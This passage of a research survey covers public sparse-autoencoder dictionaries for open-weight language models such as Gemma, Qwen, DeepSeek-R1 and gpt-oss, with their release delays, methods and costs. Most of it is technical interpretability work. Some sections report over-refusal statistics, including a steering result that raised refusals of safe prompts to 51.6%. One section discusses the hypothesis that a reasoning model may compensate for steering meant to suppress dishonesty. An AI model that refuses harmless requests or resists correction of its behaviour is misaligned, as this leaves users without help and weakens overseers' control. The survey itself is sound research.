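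The team gave a few of the dictionaries another short round of training to deal with the mismatch between FVU and delta loss. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some do much more damage to the model's predictions. The loss in this round is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}.$$

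MSE is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The factor $\alpha$ brings the two terms to the same size, so $\beta=1$ weights them equally and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

A model can spread one feature over several layers, and separate SAEs would represent it with separate latents. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of several layers together, so one latent can represent the feature in all of them. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders are "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads from one layer and can write only to that layer and later ones. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, a latent that reads at layer 9 can help rebuild the residual stream at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. McDougall and colleagues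 list these crosscoders separately from the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which rebuild MLP outputs.

CLTs exist only for the two smallest models, probably because CLTs are so large. By the formula in the previous section, a CLT for the 26-layer 1B model is about 7 times the size of a per-layer set with the same number of latents. For the 62-layer 27B model, it would be about 16 times the size.

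To save training time, the team built the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. It first tried joining latents from different layers, but many were near-duplicates, since neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The revised procedure works through the layers in order:

1. Take the first latents of the earliest layer's dictionary. Matryoshka training makes these the most generally useful.
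2. For each one, find the most similar latent in each later layer, using the dot product of the early decoder direction with the later encoder direction, and mark it as unavailable.
3. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that remain.
4. Start training with a high target L0 and lower it to the final value over 50,000 steps.

The decoder directions changed during training but stayed fairly close to their initial values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. The same result could occur if training settled near its starting point, and a comparison with a randomly initialised crosscoder would help separate the two explanations.

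The team also let the layers compete for active latents. The number of active latents per layer rose with depth, then fell near the end of the model. Zhuo and colleagues also let the layers compete in their CLT for Qwen3 8B.

### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4, the generation after Gemma 3, on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). It launched in four sizes (The Next Web, 2026, *Google launches Gemma 4*), and a 12B model followed on 3 June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Google DeepMind now lists E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B and 31B. The E models are small models for phones and laptops, and the 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

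Outsiders published the first dictionaries that turned up for these models.

| Gemma 4 model | Made by | Public by | Delay | Residual-stream layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B base | rhizomatous | 16 May 2026 | at most 44 days | all 35 |
| E4B base | Decode Research | May 2026 | at most 59 days | 7, 21 and 35 |
| E2B | David Chanin | June 2026 | at most 89 days | 17 |
| 31B | David Chanin | 6 June 2026 | at most 65 days | 30 |

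An individual, rhizomatous, published the full set for E2B in *gemma-loupe*. It has 49,152 latents per layer and was trained on a billion tokens of English web text, compared with 4 to 16 billion for the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope. It does not cover the parts of the model that process images and sound. Another third-party project, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, covers the instruction-tuned E2B layer by layer.

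The other three rows appear to belong to one set of Matryoshka SAEs. Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* page credits the E4B dictionary to Decode Research, an interpretability group. Neuronpedia credits the other two to David Chanin, but its entry for the 31B dictionary points to a Decode Research repository. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* lists 131,000 latents at layer 30 of the 31B model, and the Neuronpedia page for E2B lists 65,000 at layer 17. Neither is a suite, because each covers only one layer. None of these releases covers the 12B or the 26B A4B.

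The Gemma 4 E4B SAEs were trained on the base model and fail on the instruction-tuned one. atawfeek, in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, measured an FVU of about 1,009 at layer 7, 269 at layer 21 and 70 at layer 35, where any value above 1 is worse than predicting the mean activation. After further training on about 25 million tokens, half of them chat, FVU fell to between 0.13 and 0.19. These are one person's unreviewed tests and did not include delta loss. But the original SAEs worked tolerably on the base model at layers 21 and 35 under the same conditions, so a simple fault in the test is unlikely. Good transfer from base to instruction-tuned models in Gemma 2 evidently doesn't guarantee it in later generations.

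atawfeek's measurements on the base model show how much FVU can depend on a few tokens. On long passages it was 81% at layer 7, but one token in a thousand accounted for 88% of the squared error there. Without those tokens, FVU was about 10% at all three layers. A test on seven short, clean texts had missed the problem entirely.

Google itself seems to have published no dictionaries for Gemma 4. On 19 August 2026, Google's Gemma Scope documentation still listed suites only for Gemma 3 and Gemma 2. If Google has released none since, the delay for a Google-made suite had reached 188 days by 7 October. Gemma Scope 2 came out 282 days after Gemma 3, so it is too early to conclude that Google has stopped making these suites. The same delay for Gemma 4 would end on 9 January 2027.

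## Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Scope

Alibaba published its first suite, Qwen-Scope, 21 months after Google published Gemma Scope. Qwen-Scope covers two generations of Qwen models, and the delay between model release and suite was much longer for one generation than for the other.

### The dates

Alibaba's Qwen team announced the Qwen-Scope suite on X on 30 April 2026 (Qwen, 2026). GMT8 Press (2026) reported the same day that the release included the weights. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described the suite in May. Alibaba had released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, so the delay for Qwen3 was 366 days.

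The dates for Qwen3.5 are less exact. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes the 397-billion-parameter model as the first open one in the series and cites trackers that date it to 16 or 17 February 2026. The smaller models in Qwen-Scope can't have come out earlier, so their delay was at most 73 days. Vicentino's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* dates Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) to March, so the delay for the 9B model was at least 30 days.

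| Model | Version | Layers | Latents per SAE | L0 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | base | 28 | 32,768 | 50 and 100 | 366 days |
| Qwen3 8B | base | 36 | 65,536 | 50 and 100 | 366 days |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | base | 48 | 32,768 / 131,072 | 50 / 100 | 366 days |
| Qwen3.5 2B | base | 24 | 32,768 | 50 and 100 | at most 73 days |
| Qwen3.5 9B | base | 32 | 65,536 | 50 and 100 | at most 73 days |
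| Qwen3.5 27B | instruction-tuned | 64 | 81,920 | 50 and 100 | at most 73 days |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | base | 40 | 32,768 / 131,072 | 50 / 100 | at most 73 days |

The average delay over the seven models is 199 days, counting 73 days for each Qwen3.5 model, but no model had a delay close to that. The average would have been 73 days if Alibaba had left out the Qwen3 models, so covering more models makes the company look slower.

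The year-long delay for Qwen3 probably depended more on when Alibaba decided to publish than on how long the work took. One of the training methods in *Qwen-Scope* comes from a paper presented at ICLR 2026, in work that already used SAEs for Qwen3. Researchers submit such papers months before the conference, so the Qwen team probably had working SAEs well before it released any.

### What is in the suite

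Each of the 14 groups contains one SAE per layer for one model at one setting, for a total of 544 SAEs, all on the residual stream. Counting each combination of layer and width once, they have about 26 million latents, fewer than Gemma Scope. The suite has no transcoders and no SAEs for the attention or MLP outputs, so researchers who want to trace a computation need the separate Qwen3 transcoders.

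Like Google, Alibaba could train its SAEs on its own pretraining data. Deng and colleagues used TopK with an extra loss that revives dead latents, and report that almost all the SAEs ended with negligibly few dead latents. They also filtered out extremely large activations, which mostly occurred at the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the release doesn't specify the threshold, which makes the SAEs harder to evaluate fairly. The main text of *Qwen-Scope* reports no FVU or delta loss.

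Qwen-Scope omits the largest Qwen models, including the 397B model, which has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest one it covers. It also omits the 4B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models.

People can browse some of the latents on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, but the site doesn't run new text through the models. Deng and colleagues also forbid using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities except in scientific research.

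### Dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. "A3B" means that about 3 billion parameters are active for each token.

An SAE on the residual stream works as usual in the mixture-of-experts models, because the experts add their output to the same vector. But that vector is small for the size of the model. Qwen3 30B-A3B has activations with 2,048 dimensions, the same as the 1.7B model, while the dense 27B model has 5,120. If the 30B model represents more concepts than the 1.7B model in the same number of dimensions, a dictionary of the usual width will miss more of them.

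This may be why Deng and colleagues added SAEs with 64 latents per activation dimension instead of 16, though they say only that the wider ones capture finer-grained features. They don't report how much the extra width helps, and comparing the released SAEs can't isolate its effect because the wider ones also have twice the L0.

A transcoder's task would be harder than an SAE's, because it would also have to reproduce the router's choices. Suppose the router sends any input $x$ below 3 to an expert that returns $x$, and any other input to an expert that returns $x+2$. The output jumps from 3 to 5 at $x=3$. A transcoder with plain ReLU latents can only approximate this, because its output never jumps. JumpReLU latents can jump, but the dictionary then has to use some of them for the routing. Qwen-Scope does not include a test of how much this matters in practice.

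### Uses that don't require naming the latents

Deng and colleagues used the suite to steer replies, analyse benchmarks, classify and generate data, and correct faults during training. Several of these uses don't require knowing what any latent represents.

One is finding redundant benchmarks. A benchmark is redundant if a small random part of it ranks models in the same order as the whole. Testing this directly requires running many models, so the team recorded which latents were active on the last token of each question and computed

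$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $|F|$ is the number of distinct latents the whole benchmark activates, and $c_n$ is the average share of them that $n$ random questions activate. If two questions activate the same two latents, then $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and the score is $2/2 = 1$. If each activates two latents of its own, $c_1 = 0.5$, $c_2 = 1$ and the score is $1.5/4 \approx 0.38$.

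Across 17 benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct measure, which the team computed from 26 pretrained checkpoints. Benchmark size alone doesn't explain the result, since SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy. The team didn't compare the score with a simpler one, such as the similarity of the questions' wording.

The same data show that MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that the school-level GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Deng and colleagues conclude that a collection containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which is a strong claim given that MATH does not activate the other 37% of GSM8K's latents.

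Detecting toxic text doesn't require naming the latents either. The team scored each latent by the share of toxic texts on which it was active minus the share of clean texts on which it was active. The classifier flags a new text if any of the few highest-scoring latents is active anywhere in it. On English, it reached an F1 above 0.90 at the best layers of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Latents chosen on English text also worked well for Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Using a tenth of the 4,000 labelled texts per language gave about 99% of the performance. The team didn't test an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations, so it's unclear whether the SAE improves on one.

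The team also used latents to stop models from slipping into the wrong language. It found a Chinese latent by comparing average activity across languages. In replies that slipped into Chinese, the latent's value rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. Removing its direction from the activation reduced the slips, while removing an unrelated language's direction did almost nothing. The team then added a term to the fine-tuning loss:

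$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \text{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha\big).$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the value of language latent $s$ before TopK applies, and $\alpha$ is its average value on text in the language the model should be using. A Chinese latent that averages $-1$ on English text and reaches 2 adds 3 to the sum. A latent adds nothing when its value is below its average.

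In Qwen3 1.7B, with the larger of two training sets, the share of replies that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. In the 8B model it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and both comparison methods reached 0.70%. The 8B model's slips into Korean fell from 0.43% to 0.07%, while the comparison methods reached 0.22% and 0.23%. On the smaller training set, the 8B model scored 2.1 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than after ordinary fine-tuning, though Deng and colleagues say general ability didn't suffer.

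### Uses that depend on what a latent means

The two steering examples depend on labels. In one, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and turning down a Chinese latent fixed the reply. In the other, turning up a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Both examples were selected and have no success rates, so they show that steering can work but not how often it does.

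Writing new safety data depends much more on labels. The team looked for latents in layer 30 of Qwen3 8B that were relevant to safety but never active on its existing training prompts. A language model judged relevance from a written explanation of each latent. A model then wrote prompts from these explanations, and the team kept only those that activated the intended latent. The kept prompts covered 99.74% of the target latents, which is less impressive than it sounds because the team had selected them for activating those latents.

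The fine-tuning results are a better test:

| Safety data added to 50,000 general examples | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, not targeted | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, from latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

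Data written from latents performed nearly as well as 120,000 real examples. But all of its gain in accuracy over the other small datasets came from fewer needless refusals, and attacks succeeded slightly more often.

Models occasionally get stuck in a loop, repeating the same text endlessly. This is rare, so reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies over bad ones, has few loops to penalize. The team first tried steering models towards better replies, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. They instead steered one reply in each group into a loop to give the training a bad example.

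The team found the repetition latents by comparing the first and last appearances of the same token in a loop. Turning them up caused loops in normal replies, and turning them down reduced existing loops. Contrary to the team's expectation, the same latents were also active during harmless repetition, such as when a model repeated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. A penalty like the one for language latents could therefore have damaged ordinary copying, so the team didn't use one.

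Loops became much rarer than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, including the mixture-of-experts 30B-A3B. Other effects were mixed. The 30B-A3B gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 for ordinary training, while the 8B lost 2.1 points on instruction following, compared with 0.6. The experiment doesn't show that the SAE was necessary, because the team didn't test looping replies produced by a simpler method.

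### The suite for instruction-tuned Qwen3

In June 2026, another group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, described a second suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They give three reasons for it. Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of Qwen3, while people mostly use the instruction-tuned ones. Qwen-Scope's training data is private, while the second suite uses FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web text. Qwen-Scope also covers only the residual stream.

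The suite by He and colleagues has JumpReLU SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output in every layer of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, but only for the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. They promised the weights "in the coming months", so the suite was still not public in June, more than 13 months after the models' release.

The choice of training text weakens the first reason. The SAEs learned from an instruction-tuned model's activations on web documents rather than conversations, so they could miss features specific to chat. Goodfire suspected the same problem in its own SAEs trained on web text.

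In the 1.7B model, reconstruction measured by delta loss was worst for the attention outputs, whereas in Gemma 2 it was worst for the residual stream. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed FVU but improved delta loss. For the 8B model, He and colleagues give no full evaluation.

They also steered the two smaller models towards refusing requests. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a refusal benchmark, the 4B model refused 68.5% of the time without steering, 95% with the chosen latent and 2.3% with a random one. The chosen latent also raised its refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. This was partly intended, since they wanted the latent to cause refusals of any request, but it makes the latent a poor safety filter.

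The near-zero rate for the random latent suggests that steering at that strength disrupts the model, since a reply counts as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". More importantly, He and colleagues chose the layer by first computing a refusal direction without any SAE, but they don't report how well adding that direction would have worked.

### Third-party SAEs

Outsiders have mostly covered single layers or model sizes that Alibaba left out. Adam Karvonen published an SAE for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, which Neuronpedia hosts. He also published one for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* (2026) page lists under May 2026. He may have uploaded it earlier, so its delay is at most 397 days. The *qwen3 0.6b SAE* project is training one SAE for each of the smallest model's 28 layers. Its creator reports that renaming the repository during training interrupted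 the run and left the layer 17 SAE with a poor fit. Jakob Hansen has published cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3.

One of these sets, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, from July 2026, has an FVU of about 23%. A language model given explanations of its latents scored 0.725 at picking out the passages that activated them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3 8B trained on different amounts of data. One trained on a hundredth of the data recovered 98.4% of the loss, against 98.9% for the full run, and scored 0.852 on automated interpretability, against 0.866. This helps explain how individuals can produce respectable SAEs. But according to the paper's subtitle, similar scores don't guarantee that two SAEs have learned the same features.

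Kroonen AI made its SAE for Qwen3.5 9B in about four hours on one consumer graphics card. It collected activations at about 5,440 tokens per second, so it used at most about 78 million tokens, compared with 5 to 9 billion for He and colleagues. Vicentino's SAE covers one layer of the 4B model, and 39% of its 40,960 latents are dead. *REINS-SAE*, released with a 2026 conference paper on steering refusals, covers all 32 layers of the 4B base model, a size Qwen-Scope does not include.

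Outsiders have also built SAEs for newer generations. *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs* (Vicentino, 2026) describes 11 SAEs for that model. Vicentino made them narrower than his earlier ones so that all 11 would fit on one 96-gigabyte GPU, and accepted some loss of quality.

The undated *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of the 27B model and leaves between 6% and 23% of the activation variance unexplained. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of code, so the suite may describe other text poorly. The suite is meant to speed up the model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, the large model accepts or rejects them, and the SAEs help choose which information to pass from the large model to the small one. Masking the 1,000 latents most specific to code cut acceptance of the drafts by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect.

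## The largest open models: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2

Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, is the largest model known to have a suite that covers every layer. The most capable open-weight models range from hundreds of billions to more than a trillion parameters. The only public dictionaries found for models this large are two SAEs for a single layer of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Parameters | Weights public | Dictionary public | Delay | Layers covered |
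|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 20 January 2025 | Goodfire, about 16 April 2025 | about 86 days | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 5 August 2025 | Goodfire, by 8 August 2025 | at most 3 days | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 5 August 2025 | Andy Arditi, by 11 September 2025 | at most 37 days | at least 7, 11, 15 and 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 5 August 2025 | none found | 428 days by 7 October 2026 | none |
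| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | 6 November 2025 | none found | 335 days by 7 October 2026 | none |

### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is also a reasoning model, meaning it writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

DeepSeek released small models fine-tuned on R1's text alongside R1, and they had dictionaries much sooner than R1 did. EleutherAI last updated its SAEs for the 1.5B model on 26 January 2025, according to dlouapre's collection, so the delay was at most six days. OpenMOSS's SAEs for the 8B model date from February, according to Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, so the delay was at most 39 days.

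Goodfire published its SAEs for R1 itself in mid-April. A Hugging Face profile page from 20 April showed the upload as four days old. One file was wrong at first, and the model card for *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* dates the corrected version to 17 April.

According to the repository's name, both SAEs are at layer 37 of R1's 61. One was trained on R1's activations from a reasoning dataset that Goodfire built and published, and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. These datasets suit the aim of studying how R1 reasons, and some of the latents represent backtracking, where the model abandons a line of thought and tries another. The SAEs may represent R1's other abilities, such as writing fiction, much less well.

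Both dictionaries are probably small for the size of the model. Goodfire's configuration file for the mathematics SAE specifies 7,168 input dimensions, four latents per dimension and a $k$ of 128. The resulting 28,672 latents are fewer than in the narrowest Llama Scope dictionaries, which were trained on a model with about an eightieth of R1's parameters. Goodfire's announcement doesn't include FVU or delta loss.

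### Steering a reasoning model

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports two results from steering R1 that the company had not seen in other models.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt.

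Some evidence from the activations supports this. Language models often have attention sinks, tokens with far larger activations than the rest, at the start of a response. In R1 they also appeared towards the end of the stock opening, as if the real response started there. The mix of active latents also changed sharply between the prompt and stock opening and the chain of thought, and again at the final answer.

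Goodfire also found that, with some latents, R1 went back to its normal behaviour at high steering strengths and became incoherent only at even higher ones. A typical model steered with a latent for dogs instead talks more and more about dogs as the strength increases, until its text becomes incoherent. Goodfire's two examples are a division latent, applied to the question "What is 1024 times 2?", and a latent for answering quickly, applied to a question about the meaning of life. In both, steering seems to have worked at strengths of about 5 to 7 on a scale that went up to 10.

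Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 detects and corrects disturbances to its activations because its training rewarded it for noticing errors in its reasoning. If so, using steering to suppress a behaviour such as dishonesty could be harder in reasoning models, since they might compensate for the change.

The evidence for this is thin. Goodfire says it had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or why. It also reports no comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. V3 has the same size and design as R1, so testing it could show whether the effects come from the reasoning training or from something else.

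### Why Goodfire published databases as well

Finding the passages that activate a latent most strongly requires running a lot of text through the model, which few independent researchers can do with R1. Goodfire did this and published the strongest examples for every latent as SQL databases.

Someone with a laptop can use the databases to read the examples and name the latents. The SAEs are also easy to load. The mathematics SAE has about 411 million weights, or 1.6 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and Goodfire's sample code loads it on a CPU.

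The SAE needs R1's activations as input, so anyone who wants to try a new passage or test a label by steering still has to run R1. The release delay ended in April 2025, but for most people this made possible only the work that doesn't require running the model.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as two mixture-of-experts models, 20B and 120B. The company made a suite of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 in 2024, but I found no sparse autoencoders or transcoders from it for gpt-oss.

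Goodfire's SAE for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b was on its Hugging Face account three days after the model's release. The SAE's name starts with "Hackathon", so Goodfire probably made it for a short event.

Andy Arditi's set is larger. Its Neuronpedia pages include layers 7, 11, 15 and 23, each with about 131,000 residual-stream latents. The spacing matches his sets for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which cover every fourth layer. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* dates the set's release to September 2025, and Arditi last updated the files on 11 September.

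The SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a group of tokens together. Suppose $k=1$ and there are two tokens, one with latent values 5 and 4 and the other with 3 and 1. TopK keeps the 5 and the 3. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values overall, 5 and 4, so the first token has two active latents and the second has none. The SAE can therefore use more latents for tokens that need them.

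Arditi's weights were public two months before people could browse them online. On 12 November 2025, Neuronpedia's post *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced labels, example passages and the ability to run new text. The site shows examples from chats separately from examples from other text, and readers can choose to see the special tokens that mark out a conversation. This option is useful because Goodfire had found that many influential latents in Llama are active on those tokens.

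Some researchers still train their own. The SAEs in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) include several for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, which is not among the layers listed above. They use the older L1 penalty, and gpt-oss needed a far larger penalty weight $\lambda$ than most of the other models in the study. The reason is the size of its activations, which are about 34 times larger than the smallest in the study, measured by root mean square. If every activation grows by a factor $c$, the loss becomes

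$$c^2\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, c\,\|f(x)\|_1,$$

so $\lambda$ has to grow by $c$ as well to keep the same balance between the two terms. The study used values of 300 and 700 for gpt-oss and only 3 for Gemma 4 26B. Without the rescaling that Gemma Scope used, anyone who copies settings from one model to another can end up with an SAE that is much too dense.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire has trained an SAE on the model and explains in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it collected the activations.

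Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model of this size needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire collected activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would take about 350 days at 100 tokens per second, its example of a naive speed.

To go faster, Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server that runs a model efficiently for many requests at once. Generating text is slow because the server must produce one token after another, but it can process finished text all at once. Goodfire therefore prepared the text in advance, so the server only had to process it.

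Saving activations from such a server is awkward, because it mixes tokens from unrelated texts in one batch and cuts long texts into pieces. Kimi K2 is also spread over eight GPUs, each of which holds only part of the model. Goodfire saved the residual stream just after the MLP's output joins it, since at that point the GPUs have already combined their partial results. The procedure then has three steps:

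1. Copy the activations to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick and barely delays the model.
2. Have a separate process move them to the computer's main memory.
3. Split each batch back into its original texts, record which token each activation came from, then compress the data and write it to disk.

One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so ten machines finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The run used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. This excludes the cost of preparing the text, training the SAE and paying the engineers.

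The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. Kimi K2's vectors have 7,168 numbers, like R1's, so they would have taken up 86 terabytes at 4 bytes per number.

Goodfire reports using the SAE to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. But the post gives no measurements of the SAE's quality and no link to its weights. Goodfire's Hugging Face account had six public models in June 2026, none for Kimi K2. By the definition used here, Kimi K2 has no dictionary, although Goodfire has shown that making one is affordable.

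### Models with no public dictionary

The October 2026 list on Neuronpedia has no dictionary for any of these large models:

- DeepSeek V3 and V4
- gpt-oss-120b
- Kimi K2 and K3
- GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai
- MiMo, from Xiaomi
- Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI.

A model's absence from this list is weak evidence that it has no public suite, because the list omits Goodfire's public R1 SAEs. Separate searches also found no suites for gpt-oss-120b or the two DeepSeek generations, so the gap is better established for those models than for the others.

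DeepSeek V3 is a partial exception. It has the same architecture as R1, so Goodfire's R1 SAEs could be run on V3's activations. This would only be a stopgap, like using base-model SAEs on a chat model, and there is no evidence of how well it would work.

According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek V4 came out on 24 April 2026 in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. It still had no public dictionary on 7 October, 166 days later.

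### What full coverage of R1 would cost

By the storage formula from the Gemma 2 section, 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per number take

$$8\times10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 4 \approx 2.3\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 209\ \text{TiB}$$

for each site in R1. Three sites in each of 61 layers make 183 sites, or about 37 PiB. This assumes that all three sites have vectors of the same length. The total would be higher if the attention site joined the outputs of all the heads, as in Gemma Scope.

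Storing the activations for a full R1 suite would take nearly twice the storage used for Gemma Scope, but only about two fifths of the 110 petabytes that Google used for Gemma Scope 2. Goodfire's compression would reduce this to about 14 PiB. A company like Google could therefore store the activations, but a university group probably could not.

Storage depends on vector length and the number of layers, and neither grows in proportion to the number of parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters in its main network but only 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The same calculation gives 17.5 PiB for this model, less than Gemma Scope used.

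The cost of running the model depends on how many sites a team can save at once. At Goodfire's speed for Kimi K2, reading 8 billion tokens takes about 1,270 GPU-hours, or $3,800. But Goodfire saved only one site, which produced about 154 megabytes of data per second on each machine. Saving all 183 would produce 28 gigabytes per second on each machine. A team that could save only one site at a time would have to run the model over the same tokens 183 times, at a cost of about $700,000.

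The last large cost is training the dictionaries. An SAE with 131,072 latents would have about 1.9 billion weights. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training one SAE per site takes about $1.7\times10^{22}$ operations, a quarter of the compute used for Gemma Scope. This would take roughly 13,800 GPU-hours on H100s running at a third of their peak speed, or $41,000. Training about five versions of each SAE, as Google did for Gemma Scope, would raise the cost to around $200,000.

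These rough estimates leave out failed runs and salaries. A cross-layer transcoder would cost far more because, for a model with 61 layers, it is 16 times the size of a per-layer set. With only 32,768 latents per layer, it would have about 460 billion weights. Still, several companies seem able to afford a full set of SAEs, so cost alone doesn't explain why nobody has published one.

### Other obstacles

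A dictionary is of limited use to people who can't run the model. Gemma 2 2B runs on a single free GPU, but Kimi K2 Thinking needed eight GPUs. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that the weights of the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 893 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone would take 12 H100s.

The models that outsiders have chosen to cover fit this explanation. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 SAEs that Neuronpedia had recently added, each for one layer and none for a model above 32 billion parameters.

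A similar limit applied to the Jacobian lens, which takes much less compute to make. Anthropic researchers introduced the lens, which reads an activation as a list of words, in July 2026. When a model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, for example, the lens shows "spiders". It has to be fitted to each model but doesn't learn a dictionary. An undated set of files, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*, contains lenses fitted on just 25 passages of at most 128 tokens. Even so, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was a 70B Llama, and asked for help with larger ones. The compute needed to fit a lens can't explain that limit. The difficulty of running larger models might, or researchers may prefer small models because experiments on them are faster.

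Better software is making large models easier to run. In August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, a program for reading and changing activations. He says it runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 40 times as fast as the standard Transformers library (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). Neuronpedia now hosts DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though for tools other than SAEs.

New model designs also complicate SAE training. Most dictionaries in this area are trained on the residual stream, on the assumption that it has one vector per token after each layer. DeepSeek V4 keeps several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. An SAE trained on only one stream could miss features, while training on all of them multiplies the input length and the storage needed.

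Large models are also replaced quickly. DeepSeek published new weights for V4 Pro in August 2026, less than four months after the first version in April. Goodfire took about three months to publish SAEs for one layer of R1. At that pace, SAEs for the April version of V4 Pro would have come out about a month before the August version.

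## The delays compared, and the distance to the open frontier

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open-weight models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Ai2 (2025) says it released the models in November 2025 along with their full training set, Dolma 3, which has 5.9 trillion tokens. Outsiders could therefore train dictionaries on the model's own pretraining data, which they can't do with Gemma or Qwen. If lack of access to the data were what delayed outsiders, Olmo 3 should have had a full suite quickly.

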